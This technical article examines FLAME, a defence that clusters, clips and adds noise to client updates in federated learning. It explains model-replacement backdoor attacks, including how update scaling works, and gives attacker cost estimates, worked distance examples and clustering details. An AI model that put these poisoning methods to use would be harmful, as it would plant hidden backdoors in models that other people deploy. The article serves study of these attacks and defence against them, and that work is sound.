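# Clustering and clipping client updates against backdoors in federated learning, and the conditions under which they work

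## Federated learning, backdoors and the idea of the defence

Federated learning is a way of training one machine-learning model on data that many people or organisations hold and do not want to share. Phones, hospitals or home devices each train a copy of the model on their own data, and a central server combines the copies. Because the data never leaves its owner, the server cannot check how anyone did the training. A malicious participant can therefore return a copy with a backdoor, which is a hidden response to inputs that the attacker has chosen.

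Before the server combines the participants' copies of the model, it can cluster and clip their changes. Clustering groups the changes by direction and drops those outside the main group. Clipping shortens changes that are too long. *FLAME*, which Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2022, uses both and adds random noise to the result to remove any remaining backdoor.

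### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the procedure in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had in mind the data on people's phones, such as photos and everything they type, including passwords. The server holds a global model, which can be treated here as a long list of numbers called weights. Each round, it picks some of the participants, or clients, at random and sends them the current global model. Each client trains its copy for a few passes over its own data and returns the result. The server averages the returned models weight by weight, and the average becomes the global model for the next round.

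McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their weights. The average was useless when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either model alone. This is why every client in a round starts from the same global model, which also lets the server compare the changes the clients made to it.

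Write G for the global model that the server sent out and Wᵢ for the model that client i returns. The client's *update* is the difference, uᵢ = Wᵢ − G. With n clients and equal weights, the new global model is

G_new = G + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n.

McMahan and colleagues gave clients with more training examples more weight in the average. *FLGUARD* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), the preprint that became FLAME, weights every client equally, as most work on attacks does. If weight depended on data size, a client could gain influence by overstating how much data it holds, because the server cannot check this. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of attacks by cooperating clients, that the server can rely only on the updates.

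### Backdoors, and how to measure them

A backdoor is a rule that an attacker trains into a model. When an input has a certain feature, the *trigger*, the model gives the answer the attacker chose, and on all other inputs it behaves normally. A client is honest if it follows the protocol and malicious if the attacker controls it.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, produced an image classifier that recognised cars correctly but classified cars with a racing stripe as birds. They also backdoored a model that predicts the next word, as a phone keyboard does, so that it suggested "Bing" after "search online using". These triggers occur naturally in photographs and text, so nobody has to alter the input to activate the backdoor. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, call such triggers semantic. An artificial trigger is one the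 attacker adds to the input, such as a white square in the corner of a picture.

The usual way to check a model is to run it on test inputs and count the right answers. CIFAR-10, the collection of 60,000 small photographs that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used, contains 21 cars with racing stripes. A model that calls every one of them a bird loses 0.035 of a percentage point of accuracy over the whole collection, which nobody would notice. If the trigger is a white square, the model loses no accuracy, because no ordinary picture has the square. The server could test for the backdoor directly if it had the trigger, but only the attacker knows what the trigger is. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) observed in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that an attacker who only wants to ruin the model is easier to catch, because the damage lowers accuracy. Someone planting a backdoor wants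 to keep accuracy high, because an operator will not deploy a visibly broken model.

Researchers plant the backdoors in their own experiments, so they know the trigger and report two numbers. The *backdoor success rate* is the fraction of trigger inputs for which the model gives the attacker's answer. The *main-task accuracy* is the fraction of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. *AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016) already used nearly the same pair, but reported the drop in accuracy instead of the accuracy itself.

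Backdoor accuracy and main-task accuracy both need a baseline. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried a pixel-pattern attack that failed completely but still scored 10%, because a tenth of the test images really were birds, the label the attacker wanted. Lian and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding inputs whose correct label is already the attacker's target. The word-prediction model in FLAME's experiments is right only 22.7% of the time with no attacker present, so main-task accuracy in the low twenties is no sign of harm there.

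A backdoor's success rate and the model's accuracy on its main task mean little in isolation. Fenaux and colleagues note that resetting all the weights to random values removes any backdoor but also makes the model useless.

### Why one client can be enough

Averaging by itself gives some protection against an attacker who only mixes backdoor examples into the training data. If there are 100 clients, each has a hundredth of the influence, and honest clients in later rounds tend to overwrite the malicious client's small effect. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, one such attacker taking part in one round failed to plant a backdoor.

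The protection depends on every update being of ordinary size, and plain averaging does not enforce that. Take a single weight that stands at 0.50 in the global model, and suppose the attacker wants it at 0.80. The change needed is 0.30. Suppose also that the 99 honest updates to this weight, some up and some down, add up to 0.20. If the malicious client sends 0.30, the new value is

0.50 + (0.30 + 0.20) / 100 = 0.505,

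and the attacker has got almost nowhere. If it multiplies its update by 100 and sends 30, the new value is

0.50 + (30 + 0.20) / 100 = 0.802.

The same holds for all the weights at once. Let d be the attacker's desired change to the whole model. Then

G_new = G + (100·d + sum of honest updates) / 100 = (G + d) + (sum of honest updates) / 100.

The first bracket equals the attacker's model. The remainder is the honest clients' usual contribution, which is small once training has nearly converged because the honest updates then largely cancel. Earlier in training, the remainder is larger, so the replacement is less exact.

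Bagdasaryan and colleagues called this model replacement. In their image experiment, only 10 of 100 clients took part in each round, but the server still divided by 100, so the factor was again 100. One malicious client in one round immediately raised the backdoor success rate to almost 100% without affecting main-task accuracy. The backdoor gradually faded as honest training continued. When the attacker could take part repeatedly, controlling 1% of the clients was as effective as controlling 20% and only poisoning their training data.

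A group of malicious clients can divide the scaling among themselves. If 20 out of 100 clients cooperate, each needs to multiply the desired change d by only 5, because 20 updates of 5·d add up to the same 100·d. A check for extremely long updates will therefore stop a lone attacker more reliably than a group. This is why the *malicious share*, the fraction of clients in a round that the attacker controls, matters to every defence of this type.

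### Direction, length and what is left over

The smaller image network in FLAME's CIFAR-10 tests has about 2.7 million weights, so one update is a list of 2.7 million numbers. This list is a vector, which has a direction and a length, like an arrow on paper. The length is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers. In a model with two weights, for example, the update (3, 4) has length 5. Multiplying it by 100 gives (300, 400), which has length 500 and the same direction. The cosine of the angle between two updates measures how similar their directions are. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The *cosine distance* is 1 minus this cosine.

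Nguyen and colleagues sort poisoned updates by these two properties, and FLAME has a step for each of the three cases.

Clustering is meant to remove poisoned updates that point in a clearly different direction from the honest ones. The server measures the angle between every pair of updates and keeps a large group that point roughly the same way. Because the angle does not depend on an update's length, scaling a malicious update does not affect whether it ends up in the group.

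Other poisoned updates are far too long but point in much the same direction as the honest ones, so they pass the clustering step. To limit them, the server sets a maximum length, the *clipping bound* S, and clips any longer update by scaling it down to S. With S = 5, the update (300, 400) shrinks to (3, 4), which removes the factor of 100 that made model replacement work. Clipping does not change the update's direction, so any backdoor it carries still gets through at ordinary strength.

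The remaining poisoned updates resemble honest ones in both direction and length. Honest updates vary because people's data vary, so a filter strict enough to exclude every close imitation would exclude honest clients too. FLAME counters these imitations with noise, small random numbers that the server adds to the weights of the averaged model. The reasoning is that an attacker who stays this close to the honest updates can plant only a weak backdoor, which a little noise can erase while leaving the model able to do its main task. Enough noise would also counter the other two kinds of poisoned update, but it would reduce accuracy so far that the model would be much less useful.

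The defence works only if clustering and clipping remove or shrink every strong attack and noise erases every weak one, so that no attack is mild enough to pass the first two steps yet strong enough to survive the third. Fenaux and colleagues state this condition more generally, measuring an attack by δ, the expected distance between its updates and the honest ones. Suppose a filter stops every attack with δ above δ₁, and a removal step erases every backdoor with δ below δ₂. If δ₂ is smaller than δ₁, an attacker can try to keep δ between the two. In their design, the removal step is extra training on clean data that the server holds. FLAME does not assume that the server has such data, so it relies on noise alone to erase the weaker backdoors. Experiments have to establish whether the noise is enough, and the result can change with the task, how much honest clients differ, and how well the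 attacker knows the defence.

### FLAME in outline

In each round the server takes the following steps.

1. It receives n updates and computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients.
2. It runs HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions, needs no preset number of clusters and labels isolated points as outliers. FLAME accepts only a cluster that contains more than half of the clients. The L updates in it are the *admitted set*, and the server drops the rest.
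3. It sets the clipping bound S to the median length of all n updates, and scales down every admitted update that is longer than S.
4. It averages the admitted updates with equal weights and adds the average to the old global model.
5. It adds to each weight a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ = λS, where λ is the *noise factor*. The result is the next global model.

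FLAME adds noise last and scales it with the clipping bound S. Honest updates get shorter as training converges, so S and the noise shrink too. FLAME keeps no record from one round to the next, so a client that the server dropped in one round is not penalised in the next, and the number of clients may vary between rounds.

Clustering and clipping were tried separately as defences before they were combined. In December 2016, Shen and colleagues proposed a clustering defence in which the server sorted participants into two groups and treated the smaller one as suspect. The model replacement attack followed in 2018, and in 2019 Sun and colleagues tested clipping updates by length against it. In January 2021 Nguyen and colleagues posted FLGUARD, which filtered updates, then clipped them and added noise. An enlarged team published it as FLAME in August 2022, adding an argument for how much noise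 is enough. Researchers have since tested their attacks against FLAME in at least four of the nineteen studies of coordinated backdoor attacks that Lian and colleagues reviewed in November 2026.

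## Checking who may attack and what the server can see

Anyone thinking of deploying FLAME should first check its assumptions, because clustering, clipping and noise cannot make up for a false one. Nguyen and colleagues give the attacker complete control of some clients, including their data, their training and what they send back. The malicious clients can cooperate, and the attacker knows how the server processes updates. Against such an attacker, FLAME relies on four conditions:

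- Fewer than half of the clients in every round are malicious. This applies to the clients whose updates the server receives in that round, not to everyone enrolled.
- The server is honest. It runs the defence as designed, and the attacker cannot interfere with it.
- The server can read each client's update separately, since it has to measure angles and lengths.
- The server ignores what clients claim about the size of their datasets and gives every admitted update the same weight.

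Unlike defences such as FLTrust, FLAME does not need a trusted dataset on the server. The server also does not need to know the trigger or how many backdoors the attacker is trying to plant, and the design does not rely on the attacker not knowing about the defence.

When all clients have equal weight, a client with no data counts as much as a large hospital, so an attacker who can register many accounts gains influence with each one. FLAME needs a majority of accounts to be honest, so an operator has to consider how hard it is to create an account.

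### What happens at half

Nguyen and colleagues varied the malicious share from 25% to 60% in three tasks: classifying images, predicting the next word, and detecting attacks in the network traffic of smart-home devices. They report that below 50%, the server admitted only honest updates and the backdoor success rate was 0%. Above 50%, the defence failed because the attacker could supply the majority cluster that FLAME keeps. In the image task, the server still dropped some malicious updates because they differed enough from one another, but most of the updates it admitted were malicious.

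When exactly 50% of clients were malicious, the server admitted every update, probably because of the minimum cluster size. With 100 clients, a cluster needs at least 51 members, so it must include both honest and malicious clients.

Nguyen and colleagues report a true negative rate of 100% for this case, which is misleading. They define the rate as the fraction of admitted updates that are honest, so if the server admits 50 honest and 50 malicious updates, the rate should be 50 / (50 + 50) = 50%. They may have used the usual definition here, the fraction of honest updates that the server admits, which gives 50 / 50 = 100%. Whichever definition they used, the filter blocked none of the malicious updates.

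### An honest majority overall can be a minority in a round

Because chance decides who takes part in a round, a small round can differ a lot from the population. Suppose the server picks 10 clients from a very large population in which a fraction p is malicious. The probability that exactly k of the 10 are malicious is

C(10, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients out of 10. Adding this up for k = 6 to 10 gives the chance of a malicious majority.

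| Malicious share of the population | Exactly 5 of 10 malicious | 6 or more of 10 malicious | At least one round with 6 or more, in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15% | 0.015% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 0.64% | 47% |
| 30% | 10.3% | 4.7% | 99% |

Even when only 20% of clients are malicious, the attacker has about an even chance of holding a majority in at least one of 100 rounds. FLAME's condition also fails in rounds with exactly five malicious clients. With those rounds included, the condition fails in 3.3% of rounds when 20% of clients are malicious and in 15% when 30% are.

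One such round does not necessarily leave a lasting backdoor, since the server still clips the updates and adds noise, and later honest rounds may gradually remove it. But honest clients no longer reliably determine the median length that sets the clipping bound, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a single round under plain averaging.

Larger rounds make a malicious majority much less likely. With 100 clients per round and a 30% malicious share, 51 or more clients are malicious in only about 9 rounds per million. This benefit shrinks as the malicious share approaches half. At a 40% share, a malicious majority occurs in about 1.7% of rounds.

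Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME with 100 clients, 25 of them malicious, and drew between 60 and 90 at random in each round. The backdoor success rate stayed at 0% throughout. Even if all 25 malicious clients had been drawn in a round of 60, they would have made up only 42% of it, so no round could have broken the assumption that they stay below half. The experiment shows that FLAME can handle a malicious share that varies below that limit.

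### Which malicious shares are realistic

Whether these attacks and defences matter in practice depends on how many clients an attacker can control. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that researchers had assumed far too many malicious clients, up to 25% in published attacks and up to 50% in published defences. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control about 250 million phones to reach 25%.

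Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that, in practice, an attacker could control at most about 0.1% of clients if they can only tamper with the training data, and about 0.01% if they break into devices and alter the updates directly. The limit is mostly due to cost. An attacker could buy phones at around $25 each and remove their built-in protections, rent access to devices that someone else has already infected, or compromise a popular app. They would then have to evade security software and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Buying phones equal to 0.01% of Gboard's installations would cost $2.5 million, and 25% would cost over $6 billion. Someone with that much access to people's phones could make money more directly, for example by stealing bank logins. An insider at the app's developer might control more than 10% of clients, but would probably control the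 server too, in which case no server-side defence would help.

At these shares, a malicious majority is essentially impossible. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and each round includes 50 clients, only about one round in 200 contains any malicious client.

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied untargeted attacks, which try to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. They found that when 1% of clients were malicious, simple defences such as limiting the length of updates were enough to keep the drop in accuracy below one percentage point in most settings. Their estimate of how many clients an attacker can control still applies to backdoors, but their finding that so few clients do little harm does not.

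They also assumed that the operator already keeps out fake accounts. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) examined what happens without that assumption in *Fake or Compromised?*, which shares an author with the earlier paper. They distinguish real devices that an attacker has taken over, which they expect to stay below 1% of clients, from fake clients that an attacker creates, which can exceed 10%. Software that imitates phones lets one computer pose as many clients, so the attacker doesn't need to break into any devices. They priced 1,458 fake clients, enough for a 30% share in their setting, at $1,458.

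Mozaffari and colleagues say that Gboard and Apple's Siri have protections that make this kind of attack impractical. They consider it plausible where an application runs on less secure third-party software or learns from the users of a social network, which may have many fake accounts. Internet-connected cameras and routers fall in between, because criminals already sell access to large numbers of infected ones. The attacker can take over a few real devices and use their data to make the fake clients' updates look more like honest ones.

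Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, settled on 1% to 10% as a practical range for the share of malicious clients. They also objected to experiments that place a fixed number of malicious clients in every round. They calculate that if the server draws 10 clients out of 100, an attacker who wants at least four malicious clients in 99% of rounds must control 71 of the 100. When they selected clients at random and did not allow attackers to scale up their updates, several attacks that had looked reliable became unstable or visibly damaged the model's accuracy.

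One of their calculations understates the attacker's strength. When the server picks a tenth of the clients each round, they put the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, but that is the chance for one particular client. An attacker who controls 10 of the 100 clients has at least one picked in a given round 67% of the time, and in five consecutive rounds about 13% of the time.

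Attackers can do damage even when they control well below half of the clients. *XFED* (2026) tested attackers who did not coordinate, in an experiment with 10,000 clients from which the server drew 1%, or 100, per round. Against SignGuard, another defence that filters updates, the attack's impact score rose from 22 when 5% of clients were malicious to 73 when 20% were, at which point the model was nearly unusable. With a 20% share, a malicious majority practically never occurs among the 100 clients in a round. The attack was untargeted and the defence was different, so the results don't measure how often backdoors succeed against FLAME, but they show that an honest majority in every round is not sufficient by itself.

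The estimates differ mainly because they are for different systems. For a keyboard on a billion phones, with strong checks on who can enrol, a malicious share above 1% is hard to imagine. For an app with open registration, an attacker may be able to control 30% of clients for less than the price of a laptop. A third kind of system connects a few organisations, such as banks or hospitals. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe these systems as having up to 100 clients, all of which take part in every round, so malicious clients cannot be a majority in a round unless they are a majority overall. Contracts and professional IT staff make it unlikely that many clients are malicious. But if only six hospitals take part, three malicious ones are enough to violate FLAME's condition.

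### Why secure aggregation gets in the way

FLAME's third condition is that the server can read each update. This conflicts with the privacy federated learning is meant to provide, because an update contains information about the data that produced it. Nguyen and colleagues list attacks that use an update to infer whether a particular record was in the training data, or what proportion of the data belonged to some class. A server that sees individual updates can also link what it learns to a particular client.

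Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates. In a common form, pairs of clients agree on random numbers that cancel out. Suppose two clients want to send changes of 0.30 and −0.10 to a weight, and they agree on the random number 5. One adds it and sends 5.30, and the other subtracts it and sends −5.10. The server learns nothing useful from either number alone, but they add up to 0.20, the correct sum.

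The same secrecy protects an attacker. If a client sends a change of 30 where 0.30 would be normal, the mask hides it and the server sees only an odd total. The server cannot compare the directions of updates, find their median length or shorten one of them. For this reason, Mai, Yan and Pang describe defences that analyse readable updates as incompatible with secure aggregation in *RFLPA*.

Many operators do not yet face the conflict between secure aggregation and FLAME. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine industrial and five university platforms for federated learning, and found that five of the industrial ones do not offer secure aggregation. Only three of the 14 list any defence against poisoned updates, and none lists FLAME. An operator without secure aggregation can run FLAME directly, but its clients must then trust the server with their updates.

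### FLAME with two servers

Nguyen and colleagues also designed a private version of FLAME, in which two servers run the defence together without either seeing a client's update.

1. Each client splits every number in its update into two random-looking shares that add up to the original. A change of 0.30 might become 7.12 and −6.82. The client sends one share to server A and the other to server B.
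2. The servers jointly compute the cosine distance between every pair of clients. Adding two secret numbers is easy, because each server just adds the shares it holds. To multiply them, the servers have to exchange messages, and each cosine distance takes a multiplication for every weight in the model.
3. The servers group the clients with DBSCAN, the predecessor of HDBSCAN. HDBSCAN first builds a tree that connects all the points, which is very slow to do on secret shares. DBSCAN skips the tree but needs a fixed limit on how far apart two neighbours can be, so the servers search for a suitable limit by repeatedly halving the range.
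4. The servers compute the lengths of the updates, clip the admitted ones and average them, still on shares, to obtain the new global model.

Replacing HDBSCAN did little harm to the filtering. It improved the filtering on CIFAR-10, where the private version dropped every malicious update and ordinary FLAME let a few through.

Running time is a much bigger problem. For the word-prediction model trained on Reddit posts, which has about 20 million weights, the servers took a little over six hours (22,082 seconds) to run one round with 100 clients. Private computation made the steps up to about a thousand times slower. At that rate, 100 rounds would take 26 days. Nguyen and colleagues consider this acceptable because phones are often offline and the server has to wait for them anyway. That may be so for a keyboard that improves over several months, but not for a system that has to learn about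 a new attack within a day. The test also used a fast local network to connect the two servers. Servers run by two independent organisations would normally be farther apart, so every exchange of messages would take longer.

This version keeps updates private only if the two servers do not collude, because they could reconstruct every update by pooling their shares. Each server must also follow the protocol, even if it tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. Most clients must still be honest, because the servers apply the same clustering rule as before.

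Others have tried to make private clustering faster or less dependent on these conditions. *FLVoogd* (Tian, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, also uses DBSCAN but computes it with only addition, multiplication and comparison, because division and square roots are especially slow on secret shares. The tests went up to 19 malicious clients out of 40, and Tian warns that the method does not suit clients whose data differ greatly. *MUDGUARD* (2022) is designed to train correctly even when most clients are malicious, using a technique called Model Segmentation.

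### Servers that cheat

A server that departs from the protocol could, for instance, falsify the distances to get honest clients dropped. Earlier systems rarely protected against this. Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu note in *Mario*, a separate project from FLAME, that existing multi-server designs either guaranteed a correct result only if the servers followed the protocol, or kept the updates secret without guaranteeing a correct result.

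Yordanov's bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience* (2025), rebuilt FLAME to withstand servers that cheat. Each secret number has an authentication code, which is the number multiplied by a secret key. A server that changes its share must also change the code to match, and it has a negligible chance of guessing how without the key.

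With 50 clients and a model of 100,000 weights, a round took 55 seconds and the servers exchanged 8.3 gigabytes of data. Computing the cosine distances took 41 of those seconds and 8.0 of those gigabytes, while clipping and noise together took about one second. The times exclude the clients' training and most of the preparation that such protocols do in advance. Yordanov did not test whether this version still removes backdoors, although it differs from the original by using DBSCAN and by approximating the normally distributed noise with a sum of 12 random numbers.

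The amount of data grows in proportion to the number of weights and to the square of the number of clients, because the servers compare every client with every other. Going from 10 clients to 50 raised the data for the cosine distances from 320 megabytes to 8,000, a factor of 25. If the same rule holds for larger models, the 2.7-million-weight network from FLAME's CIFAR-10 tests would need about 860 gigabytes per round with 100 clients. Yordanov's ordinary laptop could not complete the test with 300,000 weights for more than 10 clients.

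If 30% of clients are malicious, sampling 100 clients per round instead of 10 makes a malicious majority very unlikely, but it also raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950. An operator who wants to keep the updates private must therefore make about 110 times as many private comparisons.

Yordanov also tried to save time by revealing the lengths of the updates and the angles between them, though not the updates themselves. This saved only two of the 55 seconds, because the servers still had to compute the angles on secret shares before revealing them. The angles also show which clients have similar data. Yordanov concluded that the time saved was not worth the loss of privacy.

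*PRoVeFL* (2026) lets outsiders check the servers' arithmetic instead. For each of its numbers u, a client publishes a commitment gᵘ, where g is a public element of a group in which recovering u from gᵘ is infeasible. Dividing one client's commitment by another's gives g raised to the difference between their numbers. If a server claims the difference is d, anyone can compute gᵈ and see whether it matches. *PRoVeFL* applies such checks to three other defences, including Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours. Krum, like FLAME, needs distances between pairs of clients, but the checks do not cover FLAME's clustering.

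### Proving that an update is short enough

A client can also prove that the length of its update is below a fixed bound without revealing anything else about the update. In *RoFL* (2021), one server runs ordinary secure aggregation, and each client sends such a proof with its masked update. If the proof fails, the server discards the update and flags the client. The updates stay private even if the server is malicious, but malicious clients are limited only if the server performs the checks honestly.

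*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) describes how Bulletproofs, the type of proof RoFL uses, scale with the number of weights in the model. The proof's size grows with the logarithm of that number, so doubling the model adds only a small, constant amount. The time needed to create or check a proof grows in proportion to the number of weights, and a phone has to create the proof.

Such a proof can replace clipping, but the server does not see the updates' lengths, so it cannot use their median as the bound, as FLAME does. RoFL's bound must instead be set in advance. Since honest updates shrink during training, a bound loose enough for the early rounds lets an attacker's updates exceed the honest ones in length by more in later rounds.

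*AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses two servers and protects against cheating by servers as well as clients. Yordanov describes its checks as adaptive limits on an update's length and on its largest single entry. On the laptop used for the FLAME tests, with 40 clients and 100,000 weights, AlphaFL took 8.8 seconds and 146 megabytes per round, compared with 38.7 seconds and 5,355 megabytes for FLAME. Its resource use grows only in proportion to the number of clients because it checks each update separately. This makes the large rounds that keep an honest majority safe practical. But neither RoFL nor AlphaFL checks an update's direction, so a malicious update of normal length passes their checks whichever way it points.

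## Grouping updates and deciding which to drop

The server has to compare updates by their directions to catch malicious ones of normal length. Defences before FLAME also grouped or ranked updates, but each worked only if honest and malicious clients differed in a specific way.

### Cosine distance

For two updates u and v, the cosine distance is

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. The distance runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions.

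In this example, seven clients, two of them malicious, train a model with two weights. The angles in the table are measured from the direction (1, 0).

| Client | Update | Length | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (1.0, 0.1) | 1.00 | 6° |
| B, honest | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.92 | 13° |
| C, honest | (1.1, 0) | 1.10 | 0° |
| D, honest | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.85 | 21° |
| E, honest, unusual data | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.92 | 77° |
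| X, malicious | (−0.5, 1.5) | 1.58 | 108° |
| Y, malicious | (4.0, 1.2) | 4.18 | 17° |

The distance between A and Y is 1 − 4.12 / (1.005 × 4.176) = 0.018. If the attacker multiplied Y by 10, the top and bottom of the fraction would both grow tenfold, so the distance would stay the same. X is much farther from A, at 1.22. E is a problem for any rule based on direction, because it is closer to X (0.14) than to D (0.45), its nearest honest neighbour.

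### What the older rules assume

Auror, the clustering defence by Shen and colleagues, relies on malicious updates forming one group and honest updates another. They developed it for models that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs, on which their attacks had a 99% success rate. Auror uses k-means to split the updates into two groups, then drops the smaller one. K-means needs the number of groups in advance and starts with one centre for each. It assigns each update to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

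The best two-way split of the seven updates separates Y from the other six, because Y is much longer. The server would drop Y and average X with the five honest updates.

Krum relies on honest updates lying close together. The server scores each update by adding up the squared straight-line distances to its nearest neighbours, then uses the lowest-scoring update as the result of the round. If the server expects f malicious clients out of n, it counts n − f − 2 neighbours, which is three in the example. A and B tie for the lowest score at 0.12, while Y scores 30.7, so Krum avoids both malicious updates. But it also discards four honest updates, and the server has to guess f. In the example, the two malicious updates could not win just by being alike. At least two of each one's three nearest neighbours are honest, so a winning malicious update would also have to lie close to honest ones.

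FoolsGold assumes nearly the opposite, that malicious clients' updates should resemble one another because they share a goal, while honest clients' updates should differ more because their data differ. The server therefore gives less weight to updates whose directions are very similar. In the example, A, B, C, D and Y would get less weight than E and X.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, Auror and Krum need honest clients' data to be IID, meaning that it all comes from the same distribution, while FoolsGold needs honest data to be non-IID and the malicious clients' data to be alike. Nguyen and colleagues tested the three rules against constrain-and-scale, an attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues that trains a malicious model with a penalty for straying from the global model. With Krum or Auror, the backdoor success rate was 100% on Reddit posts, CIFAR-10 images and smart-home traffic. With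 FoolsGold, it was 0% on Reddit posts, where people write about different things, but 100% on the other two.

Plain averaging did better than all three on CIFAR-10, with a backdoor success rate of 81.9%. A rule that drops honest updates and keeps malicious ones raises the malicious share of the remaining updates. Krum is the extreme case because it selects only one update, and if that update is malicious, no honest update dilutes it.

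Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented these rules to compare them with their own. *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring updates instead of using just one. Each round had 20 clients, four of them malicious. Multi-Krum dropped all four and no honest clients against both model replacement and CerP, an attack that keeps malicious updates close to honest ones. But the reported rates imply that Multi-Krum dropped exactly four updates in every test, even when it dropped the wrong four, so the server apparently knew how many clients were malicious. It would not know this in practice.

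### Why two groups are not enough

Using a fixed number of groups can fail when an attacker plants several backdoors at once, because updates carrying different backdoors can differ from one another as much as from the honest ones. If there are at least as many backdoors as groups, then counting the honest updates, there are more kinds of update than groups, so at least two kinds must share a group. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a malicious update will probably be grouped with the honest ones. This is likely but not certain, since the kinds that share a group could all be malicious.

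The attacker can also send decoys, which are updates that carry no backdoor and only have to look unusual. Nguyen and colleagues show a case in which some malicious clients plant a backdoor while others return random models. K-means puts the random models in one group and the backdoored models in the other with the honest ones, so dropping the smaller group removes only the decoys. Y does the same in the seven-client example, where it takes up one of the two groups and leaves X with the honest clients. Using three groups would not solve this, because the attacker could add another kind of decoy.

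FLAME keeps only a majority group of clients and treats the rest as outliers, so eight backdoors are no harder to stop than one. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on the smart-home data with 100 clients, dividing one, two, four or eight backdoors among the 40 malicious ones. The backdoor success rate was 0% each time, and the filtering rates they report correspond to dropping all 40 malicious clients and two of the 60 honest ones. FLAME also stopped the attack when each malicious client tried to plant four backdoors.

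They also tried two-group k-means with a fixed clipping bound and a fixed amount of noise. On CIFAR-10, this gave a backdoor success rate of 51.9% and a main-task accuracy of 60.2%, compared with 0% and 89.9% for FLAME. Since the clipping and noise also differed, the experiment does not show how much of the difference comes from clustering.

### HDBSCAN step by step

For n clients, FLAME sets HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size to n/2 + 1 and its min_samples setting to 1. With seven clients, n/2 + 1 is 4.5, which rounds down to 4, the smallest majority.

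1. **Distances.** The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates, which makes 21 distances for seven clients.
2. **Minimum spanning tree.** HDBSCAN connects all the updates with n − 1 links, chosen so that their total length is as small as possible. In the example, the six links are D–Y (0.0023), B–Y (0.0026), A–C (0.0050), A–B (0.0071), E–X (0.14) and D–E (0.45).
3. **Merge tree.** Each update starts as its own group. HDBSCAN goes through the links from shortest to longest and merges the two groups that each link connects. D and Y merge first, and B joins them. A and C form a pair, which the A–B link then merges with the other three to make a group of five. E and X form another pair, and the last link joins everyone.
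4. **Selection.** Only two groups in the merge tree have at least four members, the group of five and the group of all seven. HDBSCAN selects the group of five, whose members are much closer together.
5. **Outliers.** HDBSCAN labels the updates outside the selected group, E and X, as outliers, and the server drops them.

The server admits A, B, C, D and Y. It has removed one malicious update, but it has also removed the update of an honest client with unusual data and admitted Y, a malicious update about four times as long as it should be. FLAME handles updates like Y in the clipping step.

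The min_samples setting controls how much the density around each update affects HDBSCAN's clustering. Higher values make it label more points as outliers. In an example on images of digits in the documentation of the Python library hdbscan, most points are outliers when min_samples is 60 and very few are when it is 1. At 1, density has no effect on the links, and HDBSCAN merges the nearest groups first. If min_samples is unset, the library uses the minimum cluster size, which would be 51 for 100 clients. Someone who copies only FLAME's cluster size will therefore run a much stricter filter than FLAME's.

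### Why the library must allow a single cluster

To get a cluster from the library, the user must set the option allow_single_cluster to true, in addition to the two settings that Nguyen and colleagues give. FLAME requires a cluster to contain more than half of the clients, so there can be only one. By default, the library does not return a single cluster, because its selection method can be biased towards the root, the cluster that contains every point.

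McInnes's source code for the library splits a cluster only if both parts reach the minimum size. If the minimum is more than half the updates, the two parts can't both be that large, so the root of the merge tree, which contains every update, is the only possible cluster. By default, the code excludes the root, so it finds no clusters and labels every update an outlier. A server that dropped all outliers would have nothing to average.

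With the option on, the code selects the root but keeps only the members that were still together at the shortest distance. These are the members of the first group to reach the minimum size, which in the example is the group of five. The corresponding file in scikit-learn, *_tree.pyx*, has the same rule.

In their appendix, Nguyen and colleagues say that HDBSCAN compares all groups containing a majority of the updates and picks the one with the most even density. Their account follows McInnes's implementation, but in that code there is only one cluster, so there is nothing to compare. FLAME's rule is simpler than this description suggests. It merges the nearest groups until one has a majority, then stops.

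This rule usually admits few more updates than it has to. If updates join the largest group one at a time, the group stops growing at 51 out of 100, even if all 100 clients are honest and the other 49 updates are only slightly farther away. The group ends up larger only if the final merge adds several updates at once. This could explain why FLAME admitted every client in the test where exactly half were malicious. If the honest and malicious updates first form separate groups of 50, the next merge produces a group of 100.

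FLAME excludes every malicious update only if, out of 100 updates, at least 51 honest ones link up with one another before any malicious update joins their group. FLAME keeps a malicious update that, like Y, lies among the honest ones.

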